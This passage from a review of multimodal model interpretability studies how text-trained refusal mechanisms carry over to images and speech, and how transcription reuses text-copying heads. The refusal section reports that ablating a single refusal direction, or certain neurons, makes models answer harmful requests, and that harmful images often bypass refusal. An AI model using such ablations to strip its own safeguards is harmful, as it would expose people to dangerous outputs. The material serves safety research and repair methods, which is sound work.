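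As a control, they paired pictures with unrelated questions, such as "What is 20 + 30?", and removing the top patches had almost no effect. But Gemma does not need the picture to add two numbers, so removing any other patches would presumably have had just as little effect. A better test of the transcoders would compare removing the top patches with removing random ones in the captioning task. The removals do show that particular parts of the picture matter for particular words. Testing whether the features between the patches and the words also handle text would require running those features on written descriptions.

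## Refusal of harmful requests that arrive as images

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers have found a simple internal mechanism that controls these refusals in text. Yet a vision-language model may answer a request in an image even though its underlying language model would refuse the same request in text. Either images fail to activate the mechanism, or visual training has changed how it works.

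Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 text models with up to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream just after the instruction, where the model is about to answer. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t)$$

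Here $x(t)$ is the vector for instruction $t$ at one layer and position. Each combination of layer and position gives a candidate direction, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that controlled refusal best on other instructions.

The two sets of instructions differ in subject as well as in harm, so interventions were needed, beyond the subtraction, to show that the direction controls refusal. Removing the direction throughout the network made the models answer many harmful instructions that they had refused, and adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked about the health benefits of yoga, one model replied that the information could be dangerous.

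### Where refusal could fail

Suppose a request is dangerous only because its photograph shows a weapon. A VLM might answer it for any of three reasons:

- The model does not recognise the danger. It may fail to identify the weapon, or identify it without registering that the request is harmful.
- The model recognises the danger, but this information never reaches the refusal direction.
- The information reaches the refusal direction, but too weakly to change the answer.

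These explanations predict different measurements. If the model does not recognise the danger, a classifier trained on its internal vectors should fail to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If the information never reaches the refusal direction, the classifier should succeed, but harmful requests should lie no further along that direction than harmless ones. If the signal is only weak, harmful requests should lie further along the refusal direction than harmless ones, and amplifying the signal should restore refusal.

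All three could happen with the text circuitry intact.

### Text refusal survives visual training

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared three VLMs with their text backbones. They collected 20,531 images in seven categories, including guns, blood and pornography, and generated a caption for each. They then told the models to describe the toxic content of the image or the caption, and counted how often the models avoided a toxic response. The table shows their results averaged over the seven categories.

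| VLM | Backbone, captions | VLM, captions | VLM, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 33.8% | 33.0% | 0.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 23.5% | 22.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 75.9% | 74.6% | 4.6% |

Visual training barely changed how the models responded to text, so they still refused harmful text requests, but almost none of that refusal carried over to images. Some of the images show only alcohol or cigarettes, which a model could reasonably describe, but that does not explain why the models treated captions so differently from images.

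Xu and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layers where words such as "sorry" gained the most probability. Adding the caption's average vector to the visual tokens raised refusal, especially in those layers. The existing refusal mechanism can therefore respond to information at image positions. But the added vector brings in the harmful text itself, so the experiment does not measure how much danger the visual tokens already conveyed.

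They attribute the failure to poor alignment, because images and captions were less similar inside the VLMs than in CLIP. But cosine similarities from different networks aren't on a common scale, and visual tokens can resemble text from a different layer, which this comparison would miss.

### Images shift the signal

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, tested whether LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B represent danger at the last token by training classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests. Each request came with either a picture or a caption replacing it. Accuracy was about 90 per cent with captions and about 65 per cent with pictures, where guessing would give about 50.

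This supports the first explanation, that the models do not recognise the danger, but not conclusively. A VLM wrote the captions from the same pictures, so it could evidently identify much of what the pictures showed. It was also given the request, which may have made the danger more explicit in the caption than in the picture.

When Zou and colleagues trained a classifier on captions and tested it on pictures, it labelled about 95 per cent of the harmless requests and 70 per cent of the harmful ones as safe. The pictures had moved the vectors towards the harmless side. For requests that the VLM went on to answer, this movement had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the text models' harmful-to-harmless direction, compared with less than 0.2 for requests it refused. Even blank images moved the vectors towards the harmless side.

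*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) found a shift in the opposite direction in Gemma 3 4B, where both safe and unsafe images lay well towards refusal. The two results are compatible if any image, whatever its content, adds a roughly constant offset whose direction depends on the model. Such an offset could hide a smaller difference between safe and unsafe images.

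D'Incà and colleagues estimated the offset from images of random colours and subtracted it. Unsafe images then lay towards refusal and safe ones towards acceptance, along a direction calculated entirely from text. Their method, MARS, amplifies this signal:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big((h-\mu)\cdot \hat r\big)\,\hat r$$

Here $h$ is the model's vector, $\mu$ is the average vector for the coloured images, and $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The ReLU leaves inputs on the acceptance side unchanged. The strength $\alpha$ is set so that $h$ moves no further than its distance to the average for refused text or the average for accepted text, whichever is nearer.

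The table shows how often five VLMs refused to caption images. Before the intervention, none of them refused more than 0.5 per cent of the safe images.

| VLM | Unsafe images, original model | Unsafe images, with MARS | Safe images, with MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 7.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 2.2% |
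| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.6% |

This is the best evidence that the signal is present but too weak. If harmful images did not affect the models' position along the text refusal direction, amplifying that position would not distinguish them from safe images. Correcting for the offset also matters, since Molmo2 refused 99.2 per cent of safe images without the correction.

Pushing a model's vectors in any direction can disrupt its answers. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences*, therefore compared each of five proposed directions with a random direction of the same size. General disruption probably doesn't explain most of the MARS results, given the large gap between safe and unsafe images. But Qwen3.5's score on the MMMU benchmark fell from 50.8 to 38.2 per cent, so the intervention affected much more than safety in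 that model.

D'Incà and colleagues calculated the directions in the language model inside each finished VLM. Their results therefore show that text and images share a refusal direction, but not that the direction is unchanged from the original backbone.

### What a blank image does

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, tested 17 open VLMs on 655 harmful written requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sounded risky, with and without a plain white image. They tested five of the models with reasoning both on and off, making 22 settings in total.

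A change in refusal could mean that a model has become better or worse at recognising harm, or that it needs more or less suspicion before it refuses. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues calculated a threshold from signal detection theory:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

Here $H$ and $F$ are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the model refuses, and $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A lower $c$ means the model refuses more readily. With the blank image, Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate rose from 90.1 to 96.8 per cent for harmful requests and from 40.0 to 74.1 per cent for harmless ones. Its threshold $c$ fell from −0.52 to about −1.25.

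The image made 10 settings stricter and 7 looser, with no clear change in the other 5. Photographs had similar effects. Neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the shift in 11 of the 15 settings where the comparison was possible. The shift therefore seems to come mostly from the presence of an image rather than its content.

Adding the image lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 61.8 to 29.3 per cent in the Clean version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, but raised it from 87.2 to 95.4 per cent in the Mixed version. The two versions share an architecture, so later training must have influenced how an image affects refusal, even if the refusal mechanism itself was learned from text.

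In internal tests on five models, Zhang and colleagues measured a refusal signal, much like Arditi and colleagues' direction, at the last token before the answer. They worked out how the signal related to refusal on text alone, then used that relation to predict the effect of adding the image. The table gives the results for harmless requests, in percentage points.

| Model | Observed change in refusal | Change predicted from the signal |
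|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, image after the request | +27.6 | +15.4 (56% of the change) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, image before the request | +29.6 | +24.7 (83%) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B Clean | −16.6 | −13.3 (81%) |
| MiMo-VL-7B | −23.7 | −50.8 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | +19.0 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B Mixed | +15.2 | −0.2 |

In Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA Clean, most of the image's effect on refusal appears in the text refusal signal before the answer begins. In MiMo-VL, the signal changes in the right direction but predicts about twice the actual change in refusal. In Kimi-VL and LLaVA Mixed, the signal hardly changes, although refusal changes substantially.

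Those last two models are the most interesting candidates for a separate route from images to refusal. In Kimi-VL, the signal distinguished refused from answered text requests very well, so a poor measurement on text cannot explain the result. But the image might also act later, while the model writes its answer, and a measurement at the last input token would miss that effect.

An image placed after the request cannot change how the model processes the request's own tokens, because tokens can attend only to earlier tokens. Refusal still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with this order. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the image raised refusals from 46 to 82 out of 100 harmless requests, and preventing later tokens from attending to the image lowered the number to 55. The image therefore seems to influence the decision to refuse without changing how the model initially processes the request.

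Zhang and colleagues confirmed part of this by changing the vector at the last input token of Qwen3-VL-8B. They measured the image's average effect on that vector. Adding this effect to the vector for text-only requests raised refusals from 44 to 65 out of 100, and subtracting it for requests with the image lowered them from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. The vector at this one position therefore accounts for about half of the image's influence, at least in this model and on harmless requests.

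These experiments paired written requests with irrelevant images, so they cannot show directly why a model misses danger in a photograph. They do support the existence of the offset that D'Incà and colleagues had to subtract, and they explain why its direction can differ between studies.

### Do images use the text model's safety neurons?

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched ten VLMs for neurons that cause refusal. They replaced each candidate's value with its average on safe inputs and checked whether the model became less likely to begin a refusal. They repeated the search after switching off the neurons already found, because other neurons can take over their function.

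Li and colleagues found 48 to 130 neurons per model using harmful text, but only 0 to 9 using harmful images. Despite this difference, ablation suggests that refusal of harmful images relies partly on the text neurons. To test images, they paired harmful pictures with a neutral question asking for the steps of the activity shown. Ablating the text neurons lowered refusal of these requests by an average of 20 percentage points. In Qwen3.5-9B, it lowered refusal by 32.7 points for the pictures and only 8.0 for directly harmful written requests. Ablating the few image neurons had no consistent effect, and in one model refusal rose by 24 points.

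Neuron counts can be misleading. In Gemma-4-31B, the image search found no neurons, but ablating the model's 123 text neurons reduced refusal of harmful pictures by 26.4 points. Evidently, many neurons can jointly affect refusal of harmful pictures even though none passes the test alone.

Li and colleagues also conclude that safety information occupies about 5 directions for text and at least 50 for images. The text figure is doubtful. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the five leading text directions at one layer reduced refusal by only 5 points, and removing 100 reduced it by 7. Arditi and colleagues reduced refusal far more by removing a single direction throughout a network, so Li and colleagues' text directions may mostly miss the refusal mechanism. For images, removing 50 directions reduced refusal by 53 points, but removing 50 random directions also reduced it by 25.

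Zhang and colleagues say it is incorrect to claim that whether a VLM refuses depends primarily on the text. Their results show that images matter, but text can still matter more. With the blank image and reasoning switched on, MiMo-VL refused 71.0 per cent of harmful requests and 3.0 per cent of harmless ones, a difference that can only come from the text. Many of Li and colleagues' written requests were so clearly harmful that the models refused nearly all of them with or without an image, which leaves little room to see a shift in the refusal rate.

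The ten VLMs refused 61.7 to 100 per cent of the time when the neutral question came with an image of the harmful request in printed words, compared with 10.4 to 93.4 per cent when it came with a harmful picture. This fits the evidence that VLMs read printed words largely with heads that copy text. Once the words are in a text-like form, the existing refusal mechanism can respond to them.

### Declining because the image lacks the answer

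A VLM may also decline to answer because a photograph doesn't contain the necessary information. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) separated this from safety refusals by using 900 harmless questions that couldn't be answered from the images. The three VLMs declined to answer between 13.9 and 34.7 per cent of the questions, and never cited safety.

Suresh and colleagues subtracted the average vector for questions the model answered from the average for those it declined. Adding the resulting direction increased refusals by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. At most 1.1 per cent of all questions changed from an answer to a refusal on safety grounds. More changed to a refusal for lack of evidence in the image.

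The direction for missing evidence could still overlap with the safety refusal direction. The questions were harmless, so even a direction that made the models more likely to decline in general would probably have led them to give a reason other than safety. Measuring the angle between the two directions, and adding the missing-evidence direction when the models process harmful requests, would help show whether they are distinct.

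A refusal direction need not involve danger. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made one by comparing a VLM's vectors with and without a fixed refusal attached to the request, then used it to make the model decline requests about chosen school subjects. Such a direction may represent the act of declining rather than the reason for it.

This affects the other measurements too. D'Incà and colleagues counted stock phrases such as "I am sorry", which can occur in either kind of refusal. Zhang and colleagues' judge did not sort refusals by reason, so some of the extra refusals in stricter models could be complaints about an irrelevant image. Their interventions show that an image changes whether the model declines, but not that every additional refusal concerns safety.

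### Can text alone repair refusal on images?

Harmful images are harder to collect than harmful text, and harmful speech is harder still, so developers would benefit if safety training on text transferred to the other two. Transfer would also suggest that the different inputs share at least the last part of the refusal mechanism.

Xu and colleagues tested a method they call textual unlearning, which uses text to train a VLM to stop giving harmful responses. On the same seven categories of images, the trained model avoided toxic responses 13.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.9 per cent for LLaVA-1.6, which has the same backbone. The training on text therefore transferred to images, but the rate remained well below the 33.8 per cent that the original backbone achieved on captions. The unlearning may also have made the model refuse text more often, in which case even less of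 the improvement transferred.

The paper's own method, TGA, reached 21.2 per cent. It trains the VLM to bring each image's internal vectors closer to those of its caption, without training it to refuse harmful images. The improvement is consistent with text and images sharing a refusal mechanism that works better when image vectors are closer to text vectors. However, TGA also supplies each image with a related text from a collection that includes 5,000 toxic texts, so some refusals may be responses to the text rather than the image.

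Zou and colleagues' repair, ShiftDC, requires no training. For each request, it compares the last token's vector with the picture, $x_{\text{image}}$, to the vector with a caption instead, $x_{\text{caption}}$. It then removes the part of the difference that lies along the safety direction $s$:

$$x' = x_{\text{image}} - \frac{(x_{\text{image}}-x_{\text{caption}})\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s$$

After this correction, the vector has the caption's value along $s$ and keeps the picture's values in every other direction. On one set of harmful requests with words printed in the images, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 39.7 per cent, down from 69.3 per cent without the correction. The later layers can therefore refuse when they receive the right safety signal. But that signal comes from the caption, so the result does not show that the picture would have produced it.

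MARS avoids this problem because it uses no caption of the harmful image. Its text-derived direction also raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 28.8 to 88.2 per cent on a set of unsafe videos with harmless-looking prompts. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) also used safety signals from unsafe text, with the backbone frozen, to improve responses to written requests that become harmful only in combination with an image.

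Text-derived repairs do not always work. AdaSteer, another steering method built from text, left Molmo2's refusal rate on unsafe images at 0.2 per cent, while MARS raised it to 68.1 per cent. A text-derived direction can restore refusal in Molmo2, so AdaSteer's failure does not imply that the model lacks a shared mechanism. Whether a repair succeeds may depend on the choice of layer, the strength of the intervention and the correction for the image offset.

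These repairs favour a shared refusal mechanism, but they do not show whether it came from the text backbone. The same question remains open for Batra and colleagues' MMDiff features for unsafe content, since nobody compared them with the refusal direction. Qwen3-VL-8B would be a good model for testing this, because it already refuses 89.2 per cent of the harmful pictures in Li and colleagues' neutral-question test. Researchers could calculate the refusal direction in Qwen3-8B, its text backbone, and remove that direction from the VLM. If the VLM then stopped refusing both harmful text and harmful pictures, its visual refusals would depend on a direction that existed before visual training. If it still refused the pictures but not the text, the pictures would have to trigger refusal through another mechanism.

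## Speech and audio encoders attached to language models

Developers attach a speech encoder to a language model in much the same way as an image encoder. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for LLM with Strong ASR Capacity*, describe a typical design. The encoder produces 50 vectors for each second of a recording. The system joins every five neighbouring vectors into one long vector $z$, and a small connector network converts it into a speech token of the length the backbone takes:

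$$e = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2$$

A ten-second sentence becomes 100 speech tokens, each covering a tenth of a second.

Unlike a photograph, which can be described in many ways, a recorded sentence has essentially one transcript, with its words in the order a language model would read them. In principle, a connector could therefore turn the recording into something close to a typed sentence, which the language model could process with its existing text circuitry. Tone of voice, music and a dog's bark have no such transcript, so they are a harder test of whether the model can reuse that circuitry.

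### Transcribing with a frozen language model

In Ma and colleagues' system, SLAM-ASR, both the encoder and the language model (Vicuna-7B) stayed frozen. Training the connector took four hours on four GPUs. The system's word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words, was 1.9 per cent on an easier test set of audiobook recordings and 3.8 per cent on a harder one. The best specialised systems in their comparison scored 1.9 and 3.9 per cent.

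Much of the recognition happens in the encoder. Its developers had already trained it further on the same 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks, and without that step the error rates were 4.3 and 6.7 per cent. When Ma and colleagues removed the encoder and gave the connector simple acoustic measurements, the rates rose to 69 and 99 per cent. The language model also affects accuracy. With another encoder, replacing a 1.1-billion-parameter chat model with Vicuna-7B lowered the error rate on the easier set from 4.3 to 2.6 per cent.

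*SALMONN* (2023) describes a broader system of the same name, with two encoders that together cover speech, other sounds and music. The system could also do tasks it wasn't trained on, such as extracting keywords from speech. The developers added small trainable LoRA matrices to the backbone, so it was not strictly frozen. According to *Inherited Heads*, these matrices and the connector make up about 0.24 per cent of the model's parameters.

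### Text-copying heads at work on speech

Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, looked for the components that a frozen language model uses to transcribe speech. They suspected induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier and the model reaches "A" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and makes "B" more likely as the next token.

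Transcription has a similar structure. After the model writes "the", an induction head could find the speech tokens for "the", attend to the ones that follow, and supply the next word.

To find these heads, Fedorchenko and Alumäe used only text. They gave each language model a random sequence of 50 tokens followed by the same sequence again, and scored each head by its average attention to the token that came next the first time:

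$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} A(50+i \to i+1)$$

Here $A(50+i \to i+1)$ is the share of attention that the second copy of the $i$-th token gives to the token that followed the first copy. The ten highest-scoring heads were then blocked from attending to the speech tokens. The ranges below cover three separately trained connectors.

| Backbone | Word error rate, intact | Ten induction heads blocked | Ten random heads from the same layers blocked |
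|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.3–3.6% | 7.1–8.3% | 3.3–3.6% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.8–4.0% | 23.2–53.5% | 4.0–4.2% |
| Ministral 3-3B | 3.0–3.4% | 3.9–5.5% | 3.1–3.4% |

This is one of the clearest cases of reuse. The backbone never changed, the researchers chose the heads for a job they do on text, and blocking those heads damaged the same kind of job on speech. But with the heads blocked, Llama and Ministral still got more than 90 per cent of words right, so they must have other ways to find the next word. Induction heads made up only 33 to 40 per cent of the heads that mattered most for transcription.

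The result might also explain why the next-token accuracy of Ma and colleagues' system rose slowly at first during training and then suddenly jumped. The jump may have come when the connector's outputs became similar enough to words for the induction heads to match them. Recording these heads' attention during training would test this idea.

Fedorchenko and Alumäe also found that ablating one head at a time can be misleading. In Llama, blocking a single head in layer 8 raised the error rate to between 45 and 56 per cent, which makes the head look indispensable. Blocking it together with a second head in the same layer gave an error rate of only 3.8 to 7.2 per cent. The two heads write nearly opposite vectors that partly cancel, so blocking only one leaves the other's output uncorrected.

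### Do speech tokens read as words?

In *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025) checked whether speech tokens lie close to the right words in the backbone's input table, as they would if connectors delivered transcripts. They tested three models in 12 languages and found a meaningful match for at most about half the words, depending on the model and language.

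The matching tokens were mostly in English, whatever the speaker's language. They tended to preserve meaning in SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio. In one example, the matches for the French sentence "il est mort à Osaka mardi" (he died in Osaka on Tuesday) included "him", "die" and "Sunday". The matches in Phi-4-Multimodal tended to preserve sound instead, so the French word "mari" (husband) matched "mixtures", "aris" and "ari". Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest that the encoder's training explains the difference, because SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio use Whisper, which was trained to translate speech into English as well as transcribe it.

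Some of these matches could be accidental. A word counted as matched by sound if the tokens contained more than half of its sounds in the right order, and a long word covers many tokens. Scoring each word against tokens from a different recording would show how often words match by chance.

Spoken words become easier to decode deeper in the language model backbone. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) used two methods to track them through Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, which has a frozen Llama-3.1-8B backbone. The first method used the logit lens and measured the share of decoded tokens that occur anywhere in the transcript. The second measured the share of characters that a trained classifier recovered.

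| Layer | Ultravox, logit lens | Ultravox, classifier | Qwen2-Audio, logit lens | Qwen2-Audio, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% | 49% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 7% | 1.3% | 51% |
| 24 | 14.9% | 11% | 13.5% | 43% |
| 31 | 34.2% | 20% | 21.8% | 29% |

The logit lens can recover much of the spelling as soon as speech enters the language model in Qwen2-Audio, but almost none at that point in Ultravox. Ultravox's language model, which was trained only on text, therefore appears to do a good part of the transcribing itself. However, the logit lens works better on late layers, and it would also count a correct guess at the next word as transcription.

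The decoded words capture only part of the information Ultravox extracts from speech. When Billa gave them to a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B, its answers agreed almost perfectly with Ultravox's on sorting news by topic (a Cohen's kappa of 0.94), but the kappa was only 0.14 on judging whether a film review was positive. A few keywords can identify a topic even when a word such as "not", which can reverse the meaning of a review, is missing.

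Billa also erased the directions that best predict words, at nine layers at once. Accuracy fell to about zero on every task, while erasing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics by only 4 points. Guessing among the four topics would give 25 per cent, so the models had probably stopped producing usable answers. The erasure continued while the models generated their answers, and a model needs directions that predict words to generate text. Repeating the erasure with typed questions would show how much of the damage is specific to speech.

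Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, tested where this text-like stage comes from. Their models have no connector and instead take speech as a sequence of sound units added to the vocabulary. Training updates the backbone. Some training sequences switch between speech and text mid-sentence, but none pairs a recording with its transcript.

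In a Llama-3.2-3B trained this way, the spoken word was among the logit lens's top ten tokens in at least one layer for 49 per cent of words. The figure was 4 per cent without the mixed sequences and 2 per cent when the model started from random weights instead of Llama's. Text training therefore supplied something essential, probably the word representations, but the model still had to learn to map sounds to them. It plausibly did so by building new circuitry or repurposing existing circuitry.

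### The same six digits, spoken or shown

Comparisons between images and text often change the content as well as the format. Wang and colleagues changed only the format in their study of retrieval heads, which attend from a question to the part of the input containing the answer. They hid a six-digit number in a long video and asked, "What is the secret number?" The two versions of the video differed only in whether a synthetic voice read the digits or a banner showed them for one second.

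The study tested eight omni-modal models, which accept text, images, video and sound. Of the top 5 per cent of heads, 69 to 83 per cent were the same for spoken and displayed digits, whereas two random sets would share fewer than three heads. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.88 to 0.92. The rankings come from only three video-number pairings, although leaving out any one of them changed the correlations little.

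The heads are also necessary. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, removing the top 5 per cent of them lowered accuracy on spoken digits from 98.3 per cent to zero, while removing random heads from the same layers left it at 96.9 per cent. This result is cleaner than that of a similar test on Qwen3-VL-8B, where removing random heads also did a lot of damage.

Fourteen attention heads in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B ranked in the top 20 for both spoken and displayed digits. Removing only these heads lowered the model's score on visual mathematics problems by 22.3 points more than removing random heads did, so they do much more than find digits.

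Wang and colleagues found lower correlations when they compared spoken digits with a natural image as the target. Changing the format made little difference when the content stayed the same, but with a different kind of target the model used partly different heads. This fits the partial overlap between heads for text and image needles in vision-language models, where the content also differed. Much of the apparent difference between images and text may therefore come from what the model had to find.

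The same caution applies to the low overlaps in the five-task comparison of pictures and text, because the model has to recognise seven objects in a picture but is given their names in a list. Digits are an easy case, though, because both versions have an obvious text form. A harder test would add either a bark, a picture of a dog or the printed word "dog" to the same video and ask which animal appeared.

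### From the text backbone to the audio model

Wang and colleagues also found that head rankings on text tasks change little after adaptation to sound and video. For four later SALMONN models, the correlation with their vision-language backbones was at least 0.97. Showing that the heads for spoken evidence are inherited would also require linking them to heads that did a similar job in a text-only model.

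*Inherited Heads* makes that link for a different task, in which six people speak in turn and the model must describe what one of them talks about. The study ranked a text model's attention heads on a written version of the task with six labelled passages, then steered the top hundred heads in the audio model towards a chosen speaker. Qwen2-Audio then described that speaker in 95.0 per cent of trials, Ultravox in 85.0 per cent and SALMONN in 80.8 per cent. Steering one random set of a hundred heads gave 12.5, 45.0 and 15.0 per cent, respectively.

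The top 100 heads for the audio task and the top 100 for the written task shared 66 to 74 heads, compared with about 20 expected by chance. For Qwen2-Audio, the text model was a related model rather than the actual backbone, which makes the transfer more surprising.

Steering shows what the heads can do, which may differ from what they normally do. Without steering, the three models described the right speaker only 6 to 16 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The random baseline is also unreliable, since five random sets of heads on one model produced accuracies up to 64 percentage points apart.

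### Same words, different answers

Even when a model's representations of speech resemble those of text, it may answer spoken and typed questions differently. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Omni the same reasoning questions as text and as speech. It answered 72.7 per cent of the typed questions correctly and 59.9 per cent of the spoken ones. Most of the gap came from puzzles about who is telling the truth, where accuracy fell from 89.6 to 52.0 per cent.

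The vectors for speech and text were similar in the middle layers, but the model's preference for the right answer diverged between the two in the last six layers. Hsu and colleagues grouped the questions by which version, spoken or written, the model got right, so some divergence near the output was inevitable. The experiment still shows that similar vectors in the middle layers do not guarantee the same answer.

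Cuervo, Moumen and colleagues (2026), in *LF²AR*, suggest that a text circuit that responds to whole words may not activate when its input consists of fragments of words. They added two layers before the backbone and two after it that process only speech or images of text, and found closer alignment with text and better scores on language tests. The extra layers seem to prepare the input for circuits that already exist.

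A refusal mechanism trained on text should catch a harmful spoken request more easily than a harmful photograph, because speech carries words and vision-language models refuse printed requests more often than pictures of the same activity. But refusal could weaken for speech if late layers treat it differently from text with the same content.

Ultravox would allow a clean test because its frozen backbone still has Llama-3.1-8B's original refusal direction. Researchers could compare how far typed and spoken versions of a request move the model's activations along that direction, then remove the direction and check whether the model stops refusing both versions. They could also record each request in a calm and a frightened voice to test whether tone shifts the threshold for refusal, as a blank image does.

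### Tone and sounds without words

*AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested three audio models on properties that a transcript mostly leaves out. Each prompt ended with a phrase such as "The speaker's emotion is", and the table shows how often each model ranked the right word first among the possible answers.

| Model | Speaker's gender | Language | Emotion | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
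| Guessing | 50% | 13% | 20% | 11% |
| DeSTA2 | 85.0% | 91.5% | 33.5% | 18.7% |
| Qwen-Audio | 67.5% | 88.7% | 43.2% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 86.2% | 90.5% | 64.4% | 88.8% |

DeSTA2 also receives a transcript, which reveals the language being spoken but doesn't help identify animal sounds. It scores poorly on animals, probably because its training included few animal sounds.

Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last word of the prompt rather than to the audio tokens. The right answer became readable earliest for gender and latest for emotion. When they blocked that word from attending to the audio, accuracy usually dropped sharply, even though earlier words in the prompt could still attend to it. The models therefore seem to retrieve the property just before naming it, much as Qwen3-VL does with an object in a photograph. The heads that retrieve it could be inherited or new,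 because Yang and colleagues did not trace them or test them on text.

In Ultravox, tone of voice reaches the backbone but has little effect. Billa could recover the loudness of the speech, and some of its pitch, from every layer tested. Erasing the directions for both lowered accuracy at recognizing emotions in television dialogue only from 40.8 to 37.7 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B, given only a Whisper transcript of the dialogue, did better than Ultravox, at 51.8 per cent.

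Models with more training on sound can use more of the information in it. On questions where stress, pauses, emotion or background noise can matter, Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with the recording than with text alone, though part of that gain came from how it formatted its answers. Qwen2.5-Omni was built from Qwen2.5, a text-only model that had not been trained on audio, so the heads and neurons behind this gain are among the better places to look for circuitry that later training had to build.
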